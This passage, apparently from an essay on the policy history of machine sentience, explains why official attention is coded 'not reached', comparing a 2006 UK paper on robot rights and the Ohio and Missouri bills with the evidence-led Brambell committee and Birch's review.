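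Official attention is marked "not reached" here, although two developments could be counted as reaching it. In 2006 the British government's science office published a short paper by outside consultants on whether robots might one day demand rights, but the paper speculated about citizenship and its duties and didn't examine whether machines could suffer. The Ohio and Missouri bills do address sentience directly, and counting them would mean the agenda lag ended in 2025, after four years. But the bills would settle the question without an inquiry, whereas the Brambell committee and Birch's review both examined the evidence before Parliament acted on it.
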